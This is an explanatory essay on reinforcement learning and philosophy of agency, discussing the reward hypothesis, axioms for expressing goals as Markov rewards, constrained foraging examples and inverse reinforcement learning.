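# Does describing behaviour as reward maximisation commit us to a theory of agency?

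## Reward, agents and what a theory of agency must explain

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the study and design of systems that learn from experience how to act to increase a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model how animals and people learn and choose. Researchers in all these fields call the learning system an "agent" and usually describe it as maximising reward.

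Philosophers also use the word "agent", but in a more demanding sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* starts from a broad definition, on which any being that is able to act is an agent. It adds that the standard theory explains intentional action as caused by the agent's own mental states. Here, a theory of agency means an account of what makes something an agent, what its goals are, where its standards of success come from and what moves it to act. Someone who says that a rat or a robot maximises reward may have committed to such an account without noticing, or may only have chosen a convenient notation. People in the field regard the matter as unsettled. UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, held in May 2026, listed how to interpret "reward" among the foundational commitments that "remain underexamined".

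### A robot in a corridor

A small robot stands on square 1 of a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with a charger on square 4. At each time step the robot moves one square left or right, except that a move left from square 1 hits the wall and leaves it in place. The square it stands on is the *state*, and the move is the *action*. An engineer supplies the *reward function*, the rule that assigns a number to each state, action or transition. Here the reward is 10 for the move that brings the robot onto the charger and 0 for every other move. The run ends when the robot reaches the charger. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Always go right" and "toss a coin to choose the direction" are both policies.

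To compare policies, one adds up the reward that each brings in over time, usually counting later reward for less. This is *discounting*. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its worth for every step of delay. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that one can expect from there on. A robot that always goes right from square 1 collects 0, then 0, then 10, so the value of square 1 is

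0 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.9² × 10) = 8.1.

From square 2 the value is 9, and from square 3 it is 10. Each figure equals the reward on the next move plus 0.9 times the value of the square where that move ends, so a program can work backwards from the charger without examining whole journeys. The same rule, averaged over heads and tails, gives the coin-tossing robot a value of only about 4.3 from square 1, because it wastes so many moves on the way. "Always go right" is the better policy, and it is also the best, since no robot can reach the charger from square 1 in fewer than three moves.

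If the engineer had written 1,000 instead of 10, every value would be a hundred times larger and the ranking of policies would stay the same. Abel and Ho (2026) use facts like this in *The syntax and semantics of goals* to argue that reward is a piece of syntax, like a word in a language. On their view, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself and gets its meaning from the preferences over behaviour that it expresses.

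### From a method to a thesis about goals

So far this is only a way to set a machine a task. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton turned it into a general thesis, the *reward hypothesis*. He proposed that all goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising a single quantity, "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out to make this wording precise.

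"Expected" allows for chance, and "cumulative" means that later rewards count as well as the next one. "Scalar" means a single number, so a designer who cares about speed and safety has to combine both into one score. The word "all" means that the hypothesis covers people too. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* describes a 2023 event at which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas applied the hypothesis to human motivation and moral judgement. They distinguished reward from pleasure and pain. An athlete, for example, may endure pain in training for a later reward.

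The phrase "well thought of" in the reward hypothesis is vague. Bowling and colleagues give it a modest meaning. They treat a goal as a ranking of outcomes, and the goal is well thought of as reward if some reward function ranks policies in the same way. They prove which rankings meet this condition. On that interpretation, the hypothesis concerns what reward can express and has no bearing on what goes on inside anything that has a goal.

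*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Sutton and colleagues, 2021) makes a bolder claim than the reward hypothesis, because it concerns an agent's abilities as well as its goals. It proposes that intelligence, and the abilities that belong to it, can be seen as "subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent in its environment. One example is a kitchen robot whose only reward measures cleanliness, which a person might assess by looking in now and then. To do well, the robot needs perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, motor control to handle them and memory for where they are. It also needs enough language to predict future mess from conversation, and enough social intelligence to encourage young children to make less of it. Nobody sets these abilities as separate goals, but the robot needs them because the kitchen is complicated and cleanliness depends on them. Silver and colleagues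 think the choice of reward matters rather little. For example, an agent that earned a point for every round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, build tools and persuade people to help.

"Reward is Enough" distinguishes its hypothesis from a trivial claim. It grants that a designer can in principle produce any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for instance by rewarding each grammatical sentence. It argues that language would emerge without any such reward, in an agent that was pursuing something else. It also conjectures that powerful agents that learn by trial and error in rich enough environments will in practice acquire most or all of these abilities, though it offers no guarantee of how quickly.

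In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) objected that the idea descends from *Homo economicus*, the gain-maximising person of political economy, and overlaps heavily with radical behaviourism, a school of psychology that explained conduct by its history of reinforcement. If he is right, the reward framing already assumes a particular view of the agent. Silver and colleagues had answered the behaviourism objection in advance by pointing out that an RL agent may build and use internal states. Their reply allows for an inner life of some kind but does not describe one, and they say outright that their paper "does not delve into the nature of the agent".

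### Four questions about an agent

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde reviewed the definitions of "agent" then current in robotics and AI, and complained that most of them relied on terms such as "goal" and "action" that themselves needed explaining. They started from the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within an environment. If we separate having a goal from having a standard of one's own, that description raises the four questions below.

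In RL, the modeller decides where the agent ends and its environment begins. Silver and colleagues count only the decision-making entity as the agent and assign everything else, including the body, to the environment. The corridor robot's wheels and battery are therefore outside the agent, which is only whatever picks left or right. Barandiaran and colleagues think a boundary drawn by an observer cannot be enough, because something must also make the observer an individual, and appealing to a second observer raises the same problem. They require a system that sets its own boundary, as a cell does when it produces its membrane. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue instead that nearly every agent has several reasonable boundaries and that the choice among them is arbitrary. They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick in someone's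 hand may count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on the activity.

In RL, an agent's goal is whatever the reward function ranks highest, which for the robot is reaching the charger soon. Abel and Ho give a slightly more demanding description, in which a goal steers behaviour rationally and also combines with other goals and new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to finish a marathon uninjured will start to stretch after learning that stretching prevents injuries. A reward function specifies which behaviour is best, but it does not determine whether anything inside the robot works the way the runner's goal does.

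Barandiaran and colleagues observe that an agent can fail, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature, and they insist that the norm by which an agent fails must be its own and not an onlooker's. Suppose the engineer mistakenly attaches the reward of 10 to bumping the left-hand wall. A robot that learns to bump the wall until its battery dies has succeeded perfectly by the standard of its reward function. Anyone who calls this a failure is appealing to the engineer's intention or the robot's need for electricity, and neither is in the reward function. Bowling and colleagues adapt their result to cover both the case where the agent that does the maximising also holds the preferences and the case where a designer holds them, so the result applies whichever of them sets the standard.

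On other accounts, it matters where the reward comes from. According to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), an agent that inherits its reward function from an engineer has a normativity "borrowed, not generated", and crediting evolution with the reward only moves the problem back a level. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) distinguishes autonomy in means from autonomy in ends. The corridor robot may find its own route, which is autonomy in means, but it lacks autonomy in ends because someone else chose the destination.

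Philosophers usually explain what moves an agent to act by its mental states, an explanation that fits human beings best. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that starting from human intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead at how a system affects its own interactions with the world. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who slips off it fall in almost the same way, but the diver's own muscles caused the change from standing to falling. Being the source of a movement is still not enough to make it an action. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from within the body, but nobody counts them as actions, because no norm of the person's governs them. Conversely, a kitten warmed by its mother gets what its body needs without doing anything.

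The immediate cause of the corridor robot's movement is its policy. The policy determines what the robot does on each square, and it can do so whether or not any reward arrives. This leaves open what role reward plays when the robot acts.

### Three ways to maximise reward

If three copies of the corridor each contain a robot that rolls straight to the charger every time, "It maximises reward" is true of each robot in some sense.

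A technician hard-wired one robot so that its motor turns in only one direction, and it has never received a reward. An observer can still use the engineer's reward function to predict everything the robot does. This is the *descriptive reading*, on which reward maximisation is only a summary of the robot's behaviour.

Another robot moved at random when its training began, and a learning program used the reward to strengthen the moves that led to the charger. Then the engineer cut the wire that carried the reward, and the robot kept rolling right. On the *training reading*, "it maximises reward" means that reward was the signal that shaped the behaviour. This explains how the robot came to go right, without implying that reward plays any part now.

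The last robot plans its route using a map of the corridor and a forecast of the reward for each move. Before setting off, it compares its options. Going right at once is worth 8.1, while bumping the wall first and then going right is worth 7.29, because the delay multiplies the value by another 0.9. The robot chooses the option with the higher value. This gives some support to the *motivational reading*, on which reward is what the agent is pursuing.

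As long as nothing changes, we can't tell these robots apart by watching them. Suppose the engineer leaves the charger where it is, moves the reward of 10 to the left-hand wall, and enters the change on the planning robot's map. The hard-wired robot carries on as before, and so does the trained one, at least until someone reconnects the wire and trains it again. The planning robot turns round immediately. Since the charger is still at the other end, the robot must be following the reward and not the charge. Psychologists run a similar test on animals. Abel and Ho describe a rat that has learned its way to water in a maze. If experimenters move the water and the rat soon stops heading for the old spot, they take that as evidence of a goal, but if it keeps going there, they attribute the behaviour to habit.

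How much theory of agency a speaker takes on depends on which of these readings they mean. The descriptive reading commits them to very little. Abel, Barreto and colleagues point out that one can describe even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Being able to describe something as having a goal is therefore not enough to show that it is an agent.

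Describing behaviour as reward maximisation commits us to more if we add that useful description is all there is to having a goal. Sutton has leaned towards this view. In a 2016 note that Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*, he adopted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal when thinking of it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. This is a minimal theory of agency, and it makes goals depend on an observer. Barandiaran and colleagues reject that dependence because they hold that an observer's judgement on a system's behalf does not give the system norms.

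The training reading commits the speaker to a claim about the system's causal history, which we can check by looking at how the system was made. It also gives a partial answer about standards, because someone or something set the reward signal. It leaves open what moves the system now. The motivational reading looks most like a theory of agency. It gives a definite answer about what moves the agent and what its goal is, but that answer can be wrong. It is wrong about the hard-wired robot, and the severed wire gives no reason to believe it is right about the trained one. The motivational reading also does not settle where the agent's boundary lies or whether its standards are its own.

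In practice people shift between these readings. Sutton's phrase "well thought of" suits the descriptive reading. Taha, explaining the same hypothesis, writes that the goal of maximising reward drives everything an artificial agent does, which is a claim about motive. The field's standard textbook describes the agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives", a passage quoted in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024). It is easy to shift between the readings partly because, as that paper argues, RL has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent, so nothing in the formalism forces anyone to choose.

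The choice of reading matters for the reward-is-enough claim. Silver and colleagues call their hypothesis agnostic about the nature of the agent, which suggests the descriptive reading, but they also want reward to explain why a squirrel can remember where it buried nuts. A reward function that only summarises the squirrel's behaviour after the fact cannot explain that. Reward can explain it only if it shaped the squirrel and its ancestors or motivates the squirrel now. Their claim therefore seems to need at least the training reading, perhaps with evolution in the trainer's place. It is much less clear whether it also needs the motivational reading.

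All of these readings also assume that some reward function captures the goal. This is easy to accept when the goal is to reach a charger at the end of a corridor.

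## Which goals can be written as a reward

The goal of a robot that only has to reach a charger is easy to express as one number per move. This is harder for a taxi that has to be safe, punctual and energy-efficient, or for an animal that has to find food and avoid predators. Bowling and colleagues proved a theorem that gives the exact conditions a goal must meet for a reward function to express it. These conditions show how much we assume about goals when we describe behaviour as reward maximisation.

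### Two interpretive choices and five axioms

The theorem builds on the two choices Bowling and colleagues made in interpreting Sutton. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over outcomes, and they take a reward function to capture that goal if it ranks policies in the same way as the preferences do. An outcome is a *history*, the sequence of everything the agent observes and does up to some point. Since chance plays a part, the preferences also cover lotteries, such as an even chance of one history or another. Policies can run for ever, so they count one policy as better than another if its outcomes are better from some step onwards, however late that step is.

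Abel and Ho describe this way of comparing policies as natural, but only one choice among several. People also dispute the idea that goals are preferences. Hadi's *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)* summarises a journal-club session where Abel, a co-author of the theorem, said there was no consensus on that idea. Thomas Ringstrom suggested at the session that preferences need a reason behind them, and that *empowerment*, roughly an agent's power to influence what happens to it, could provide one.

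The theorem is that, given both choices, some *Markov* reward function captures the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, not on the earlier history. The discount may vary from step to step. The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them to show which preferences among gambles can be represented by the expected value of a single number.

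| Axiom | What it requires | Preferences that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, one is better or both are equally good | Someone cannot rank a just outcome against a merciful one, and does not find them equally good either |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | Someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate, and chocolate to an apple |
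| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged | Someone prefers an apple to a banana, but prefers a coin toss between banana and chocolate to one between apple and chocolate |
| Continuity | If A beats B and B beats C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | Someone prefers a dollar to nothing and nothing to death, but refuses every lottery between the dollar and death, however small the chance of death |
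| Temporal gamma-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the gap between them by a fixed factor, gamma | Someone prefers soup to salad, except after soup |

A group's preferences can violate transitivity even when every member's preferences are transitive. Suppose three judges rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses a cycle with these proportions to show that no single reward fits the pooled preferences. The differences in reward around a cycle must add up to zero, but fitting the majority preferences would require all of them to be positive.

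Bowling and colleagues added the fifth axiom. Suppose a bus ride could come before either a concert worth 10 or a sandwich worth 2. If gamma for the bus ride is 0.9, the gap of 8 between them shrinks to 7.2 when the bus ride comes first. Gamma lies between 0 and 1, so a shared first step can narrow a preference or wipe it out, but never widen or reverse it. The diner who wants salad only after soup breaks the axiom because the first course reverses the diner's preference between second courses.

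The proof shows what this axiom is for. The first four axioms guarantee a *utility*, a number for each history such that the better of two lotteries always has the higher average. Bowling and colleagues set the utility of the empty history to zero and define the reward of a step as the utility of that step alone. The fifth axiom then gives, for any step followed by any history,

utility of the whole = reward of the step + gamma × utility of what follows.

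This rule let us work backwards from the charger in the corridor. The preferences determine both gamma and the reward, apart from the reward's scale. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

### What the "if and only if" proves

The theorem shows that a reward can express any preferences that obey the five axioms, and Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for building that reward from comparisons between outcomes. The converse also holds, so anyone who writes down a Markov reward function and calls it an agent's goal has accepted that the agent's preferences obey all five axioms. Hadi concludes that doing so is "not a neutral modeling move". This applies even to the descriptive reading, if the description is supposed to cover the agent's whole goal and not just its behaviour.

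The theorem does not prove that the goals of people, animals or machines obey the axioms, or that an agent whose goals do obey them has a reward signal inside it. There is good evidence that people's choices break the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* cites the Allais paradox. In a standard version, many people prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so the independence axiom requires anyone who prefers the guaranteed million to prefer the 11% chance as well.

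Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is distinct from how people behave when pursuing it, so people may have orderly goals and pursue them badly. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis much harder to test on people. If choices that break the axioms never count as evidence against an orderly goal, we need other evidence that the goal is orderly. Bowling and colleagues offer none, and they state that their result assumes goals that can be expressed rationally.

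### A forager with a risk budget

Hamidi and Deacon, in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that animals have goals that break independence. They grant that having many needs does not by itself break it, because a fixed formula can combine hunger, thirst and other needs into one drive. But they think a need often works as a minimum to satisfy rather than a quantity to increase, because bodies have lethal limits. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget.

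Suppose a forager wants as much food as possible while keeping its expected risk at or below 0.1. Strategy S, staying near the burrow, brings 1 unit of food at no risk. Strategy R, foraging in the open, brings 10 units at a risk of 0.2. The forager prefers S because R exceeds the risk limit.

The forager could also toss a coin and follow R on heads and S on tails. On average this mix brings 5.5 units of food at a risk of 0.1. It is just within the budget and brings far more food than S, so the forager prefers the mix to S.

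This combination of preferences violates independence. The forager prefers S to R, and independence requires that order to stay the same when each option is mixed half and half with S. Mixing S with S gives S, and mixing R with S gives the coin toss. The forager should therefore prefer S to the coin toss, but in fact prefers the coin toss.

No choice of reward function gets round the problem. If V is the expected total reward of a strategy, then the coin toss is worth the average of its two parts:

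V(mix) = ½ V(R) + ½ V(S).

Any reward function that ranks S above R must make V(S) larger than V(R). The value of the mix is the average of the two, which is smaller than V(S), so S also ranks above the mix.

An engineer would usually subtract a penalty for risk from the food. At a penalty of 40 per unit of risk, R scores 2, the mix 1.5 and S 1. At 50, R scores 0, the mix 0.5 and S 1. At exactly 45, all three score 1. The mix can tie for first, but it never wins outright. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) calls the belief that the right penalty will solve such problems the "scalarization fallacy", and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy does equally well, so knowing how the opponent plays gives you no reason to play at random yourself. Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for problems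 with such constraints.

The same forager's preferences also violate continuity. Suppose another strategy, T, brings 3 units of food at a risk of 0.1, so that the coin toss beats T and T beats R. Blending even a little more of R into the coin toss pushes the risk over 0.1 and makes the blend worse than T, so no blend is exactly as good as T. Bowling and colleagues accept that constrained goals can violate both axioms, and infer that these goals do not always fit their notion of "goals and purposes". This is consistent, but it limits the hypothesis to goals that obey the axioms, whereas Sutton applied it to all goals.

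A defender of independence could still ask whether the forager's goal makes sense. Once the coin lands heads, the forager faces a risk of 0.2, which it refuses when choosing directly between R and S. If the budget applies to each outing, the coin is just a way to exceed it. If the budget applies to the whole policy, for example over a season of many outings, a careful planner would choose the mix. The example needs the second interpretation, and we cannot learn from algebra whether any real animal keeps such a budget. An animal that treated death only as the loss of all its later meals would obey independence and would not need the coin.

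Another response is to narrow the independence axiom. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies it only to chance in the environment and exempts the agent's own randomising. The forager's coin toss then no longer violates the axiom, and the theory can include an *entropy bonus*, an extra term that favours spreading one's choices over several actions. With a weight of 46 on risk, S scores 1, R scores 0.8 and the mix scores 0.9, so even a small bonus for randomising ranks the mix first. This gives the right order, but it describes the forager as valuing unpredictability when it wanted only food within a budget.

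### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Some goals that involve no risk budget also can't be written as a Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice can define her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of particular courses of events. For each kind of definition, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward captures.

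One of their examples requires Bob to take a different action in each of two states. Picture a robot that goes back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. Alice accepts red in the first room and blue in the second, or the reverse, but not the same colour in both. A Markov reward gives each press a number that depends only on the room and the colour, so the value of a policy is a contribution from the first room plus a contribution from the second. It follows that

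V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue),

because each side contains every combination of room and colour exactly once. The two acceptable policies cannot both be better than the two unacceptable ones if the pairs have the same total. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their fifth axiom. Which colour is better in the second room depends on what the robot pressed in the first, as with the diner and the soup.

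In another example from the same paper, Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce identical histories, so no reward can separate them. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases from the start because they define a goal by its outcomes. This is harmless for an engineer but restricts a theory of agency, because we often care about dispositions. We may want a guard who would not steal if left alone with the safe, even if the guard is never left alone with it.

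Abel, Dabney and colleagues found such failures in nearly all the conditions they tested. For each condition, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. The proportion of sets with no matching reward grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. Alice therefore has to know which environment Bob will be in before she can be sure that a reward function will convey her task to him.

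Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, showed that the button task can be expressed with two rewards, though not with one. Each press of the blue button scores 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second. A policy is acceptable if its discounted total is at least 2 on the first and at least −8 on the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that always presses blue collects 10 and −10, so it misses the second threshold. A robot that never presses blue collects 0 on both and misses the first. A robot that presses blue in only one room collects about 5 and −5 and meets both.

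We can see why the second reward helps by representing each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often, after discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. A single reward with a threshold divides these points with one flat cut. In the button task, the midpoint between the two acceptable policies is also the midpoint between the two unacceptable ones, so no single cut can separate the pairs. Several rewards with thresholds make several cuts, which together can enclose a region. Miura proved that enough of them can pick out any set of acceptable policies that do not randomise, provided that no unacceptable policy behaves identically to an acceptable one.

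### A model of the environment without a model of the agent

These results show which goals a reward can express, but not what sort of thing has the goal. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan blame this on the field's habit of modelling environments and neglecting agents. The field's standard model of an environment is the *Markov decision process*, a set of states and actions with rules for what each action leads to and what reward it brings. The current state contains everything relevant to predicting what comes next. They argue that a learning algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much reward each action will lead to, is one way an agent might work and not a general account of what an agent is.

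The corridor robot illustrates their point. We used only the map, the reward and the discount factor to find that "always go right" was the best policy. Every Markov decision process has at least one deterministic best policy, and one can compute it without knowing what will carry it out. The agent matters only as the means of delivering the solution. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan think this is why the field struggles to define even familiar families of agents, such as those that plan with a model of the world and those that don't, or to study in general how limited resources shape an agent.

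At the journal-club session, Abel showed one candidate for the missing model. It has a finite set of internal states, a rule for updating them and a policy that chooses an action based on the current internal state, but no reward. Hadi also records a correction by Henley Smith about the textbook sentence in which the agent is "always trying to increase" its reward. The sentence appeared in a 2015 draft but not in the 2018 published edition, so the textbook is weaker support for the motivational reading than the quotation suggests.

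Hamidi and Deacon call the reward hypothesis the closest the standard RL formalism comes to a theory of the agent itself. We usually understand agents through the goals they pursue, and the reward hypothesis is RL's theory of what a goal is. This is compatible with the complaint in "Three Dogmas", because a theory of goals is only part of a theory of agency. As Bowling and colleagues interpret it, the reward hypothesis defines an agent's goals as preferences that obey five axioms. It leaves open where the agent ends and its environment begins, whose standards the agent answers to and what moves it to act.

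### Do living things rank everything?

Hamidi and Deacon also claim that living things violate completeness. They argue that evolution does not rank its products on one scale. Grass and grasshoppers occupy different niches, and there is no fact about which is better. They describe an organism's ultimate goal as persisting and replicating, which is a threshold to meet rather than a quantity to maximise. They conclude that this goal does not completely order outcomes and so cannot be written as a reward function.

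This does not seem to follow, because completeness is a condition on a single agent's preferences. Nobody can rank grass against grasshoppers, but this shows only that species share no common scale. A grasshopper's own preferences might still be complete. The argument would work if evolution were an agent with preferences, but Hamidi and Deacon deny that it is. Treating survival as a bar to clear also gives a complete ordering, because completeness allows ties. All outcomes in which the organism survives tie, and they all rank above every outcome in which it dies. A score of 1 for survival and 0 for death represents this ordering.

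A stronger case against completeness concerns conflicts within one chooser. "Three Dogmas" takes it from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. At the journal-club session, Alison Gopnik brought up Bernard Williams's example of the painter Gauguin, torn between his family and his art, as a case where no single scale seems to fit. Improving one option slightly can distinguish such a conflict from a tie. If Gauguin found the two lives equally good, the offer of a slightly better studio should lead him to choose art. If he still can't decide, he probably has no ranking of the two lives.

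Gauguin and an animal at a fork in the path both still have to act. An observer can always record the option taken as the preferred one, and so produce a complete ranking for an agent that never had one. The descriptive reading of reward therefore still applies when an agent's preferences are incomplete, but only because the observer has supplied the missing ones. On the motivational reading the missing preferences matter, since a reward that the agent is really pursuing would have to settle the conflict for the agent too.

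### Memory, several rewards and a common currency

Defenders of reward can meet many of the counterexamples by enlarging the state. If the state records the last button pressed as well as the current room, the button task can be written as a Markov reward of 1 for pressing a different colour from last time. *Reward Machines* (2020) makes this method systematic by using a finite-state machine to track relevant events and set the reward. In one example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching an office, but only if it has not broken a decoration on the way. Because the machine's memory is finite, it cannot handle a reward that depends on an unlimited count of visits to a place.

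With unlimited memory, the repair always works for preferences that satisfy the first four axioms. Each step's reward is the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. Bowling and colleagues warn that a limited agent or observer may be unable to compute this reward, because it can depend on the entire past.

Enlarging the state also creates a problem for anyone who wants a theory of agency. A liking for variety seems to belong to the agent, but a Markov decision process treats the state as part of the environment. The modeller restores the reward's simple form by moving the memory that this liking depends on into the state, which redraws the boundary of the agent.

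Remembering the past does not help the forager with a single choice between S, R and the coin toss, because there is no past to remember. Over many outings, a different addition to the state can help. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple constrained problem in which no weighted sum of the rewards produces the desired policy. It solves the problem by adding to the state a weight for each constraint, which changes as the agent acts. For the forager, the weight on risk would rise after a risky outing and fall after a safe one. The forager ranges into the open when the weight is below 45 and stays near the burrow when it is above 45, so it divides its outings about equally. At each moment it maximises a single number, but the formula for that number keeps changing under the control of the budget, which remains a separate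 standard outside the reward.

Abel prefers to consider several channels of reward, which he compared at the session to the red, green and blue channels of an image. Hamidi and Deacon cite neuroscience evidence consistent with this. Individual neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger closely tied to reward learning, appear to signal errors about different features of a situation rather than one overall score. Abel and Ho list eleven formal languages for goals, eight of which can express more than Markov reward can. Some use strict priorities, and others use logic or "good enough" thresholds. They note that Markov reward makes values easy to compute, which helps explain why it remains the default.

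*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) identifies three broad classes of task that call for such alternatives: tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and *modal* tasks, which concern what remains possible. For example, an instruction to always be able to return to the starting point is modal, because an agent can obey it without ever going back. Using several channels keeps the vocabulary of reward but gives up the idea that the agent maximises one quantity. Something else then has to settle conflicts between the channels. In Miura's example, the thresholds, which are not rewards, settle them.

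Michael DeWeese defended the single scale at the same session. He argued that brains have a common currency, roughly dopamine, for valuing things as different as a walk on the beach and an apple. When people seem to break the axioms, he suggested, the cause may be the shortcuts a limited brain uses rather than a failure of the reward framework. He and Abel agreed that it is worth knowing what the reward view commits us to, whether or not we accept it.

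DeWeese's defence has the advantage that experiments can test it, because it is a claim about brains. A common currency, if it exists, would explain how an animal chooses between unlike things, and would give the motivational reading something real to refer to. But it would not establish the axioms. A brain could convert everything into one signal at rates that shift with the other options on offer, so that its choices violated independence. To attribute such shifts to shortcuts, we need a way to identify the underlying reward without assuming it from the start. Observed behaviour is limited evidence for this, because it shows only what an agent did, and it is much easier to find a reward function that matches one course of action than one that matches a whole ranking.

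## A pacing robot and the reward that fits any behaviour

A robot stands on one of two squares, A and B. At each step it can cross to the other square or stay where it is, and it always crosses. Nobody knows what the pacing is for. We can still describe the robot as maximising reward, by writing a reward function that pays 1 for each crossing and 0 for each stay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that crosses for ever collects

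1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

If the robot stays put once and then goes back to pacing, it gets 0 now and 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the later crossings. Every stay loses reward in this way, so pacing is the only optimal policy.

The recipe works for any robot that follows a fixed rule. We give a reward of 1 for the action the rule picks in each state and 0 for any other. No policy can earn more than 1 per step, and the observed policy earns 1 at every step, so it is optimal. If the robot had always stayed put, we would have rewarded staying. A reward of 0 everywhere is even simpler. All policies then earn 0, so pacing is optimal, and so is everything else the robot might have done.

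This is compatible with the earlier result that no Markov reward expresses the two-room button task, because that task required a reward to separate two pairs of policies, while here the reward only has to rank one policy highest.

### Working back from behaviour to reward

Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed it as a way to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They also gave an exact condition for a reward to explain a policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state it for rewards that depend only on the state:

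(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R lists the reward of each state and γ is the discount factor. P_π is a table of the chances of moving from one state to another under the policy, P_a is the same table for always taking action a, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of every state under the policy. The condition therefore requires that the agent cannot gain in any state by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy. We made the same check when we compared 10 with 9.

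We could fit the robot's pacing with a non-constant reward only because we let rewards depend on moves. If rewards depend only on squares, crossing from A to B is optimal only if B's value is at least as high as A's, and crossing back requires the reverse. The two squares must then have equal value, which happens only if they have the same reward. If A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, the best robot stays on A and collects 10, while a robot that starts on A and paces collects about 5.3. So the only rewards on squares that make pacing optimal are constant ones, which make every behaviour optimal.

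Behaviour can't identify a single reward, partly because constant rewards fit any behaviour and partly because rewards can differ only in their units. Amin and Singh note that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four squares are equivalent to rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, because subtracting a constant or rescaling never changes what an agent should do. They regard both problems as superficial. The serious difficulty is that substantively different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal in a given environment.

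A robot always goes right along a corridor of four squares and stays at the end. It may be rewarded only in the last square, or it may be rewarded a little more in each square than in the one before. An experimenter could test this by giving the robot a choice of two doors. One leads permanently to square 3, and the other leads permanently to either square 4 or square 1, with equal chances. If only square 4 gives a reward, the second door is better, since square 3 is worth nothing. If the rewards are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, the first door is better, since ⅔ is more than the second door's average of ½. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment freely needs only a small number of such experiments to recover the reward as fully as theory allows. Their proof assumes that the agent always behaves optimally, and even then the experiments never rule out a constant reward.

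Without new environments, we need a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Early methods chose the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) recount in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Applied to the pacing robot, with the reward for each move limited to between 0 and 1, this rule rejects the constant reward and selects one that just copies the behaviour, giving 1 for crossing and 0 for staying.

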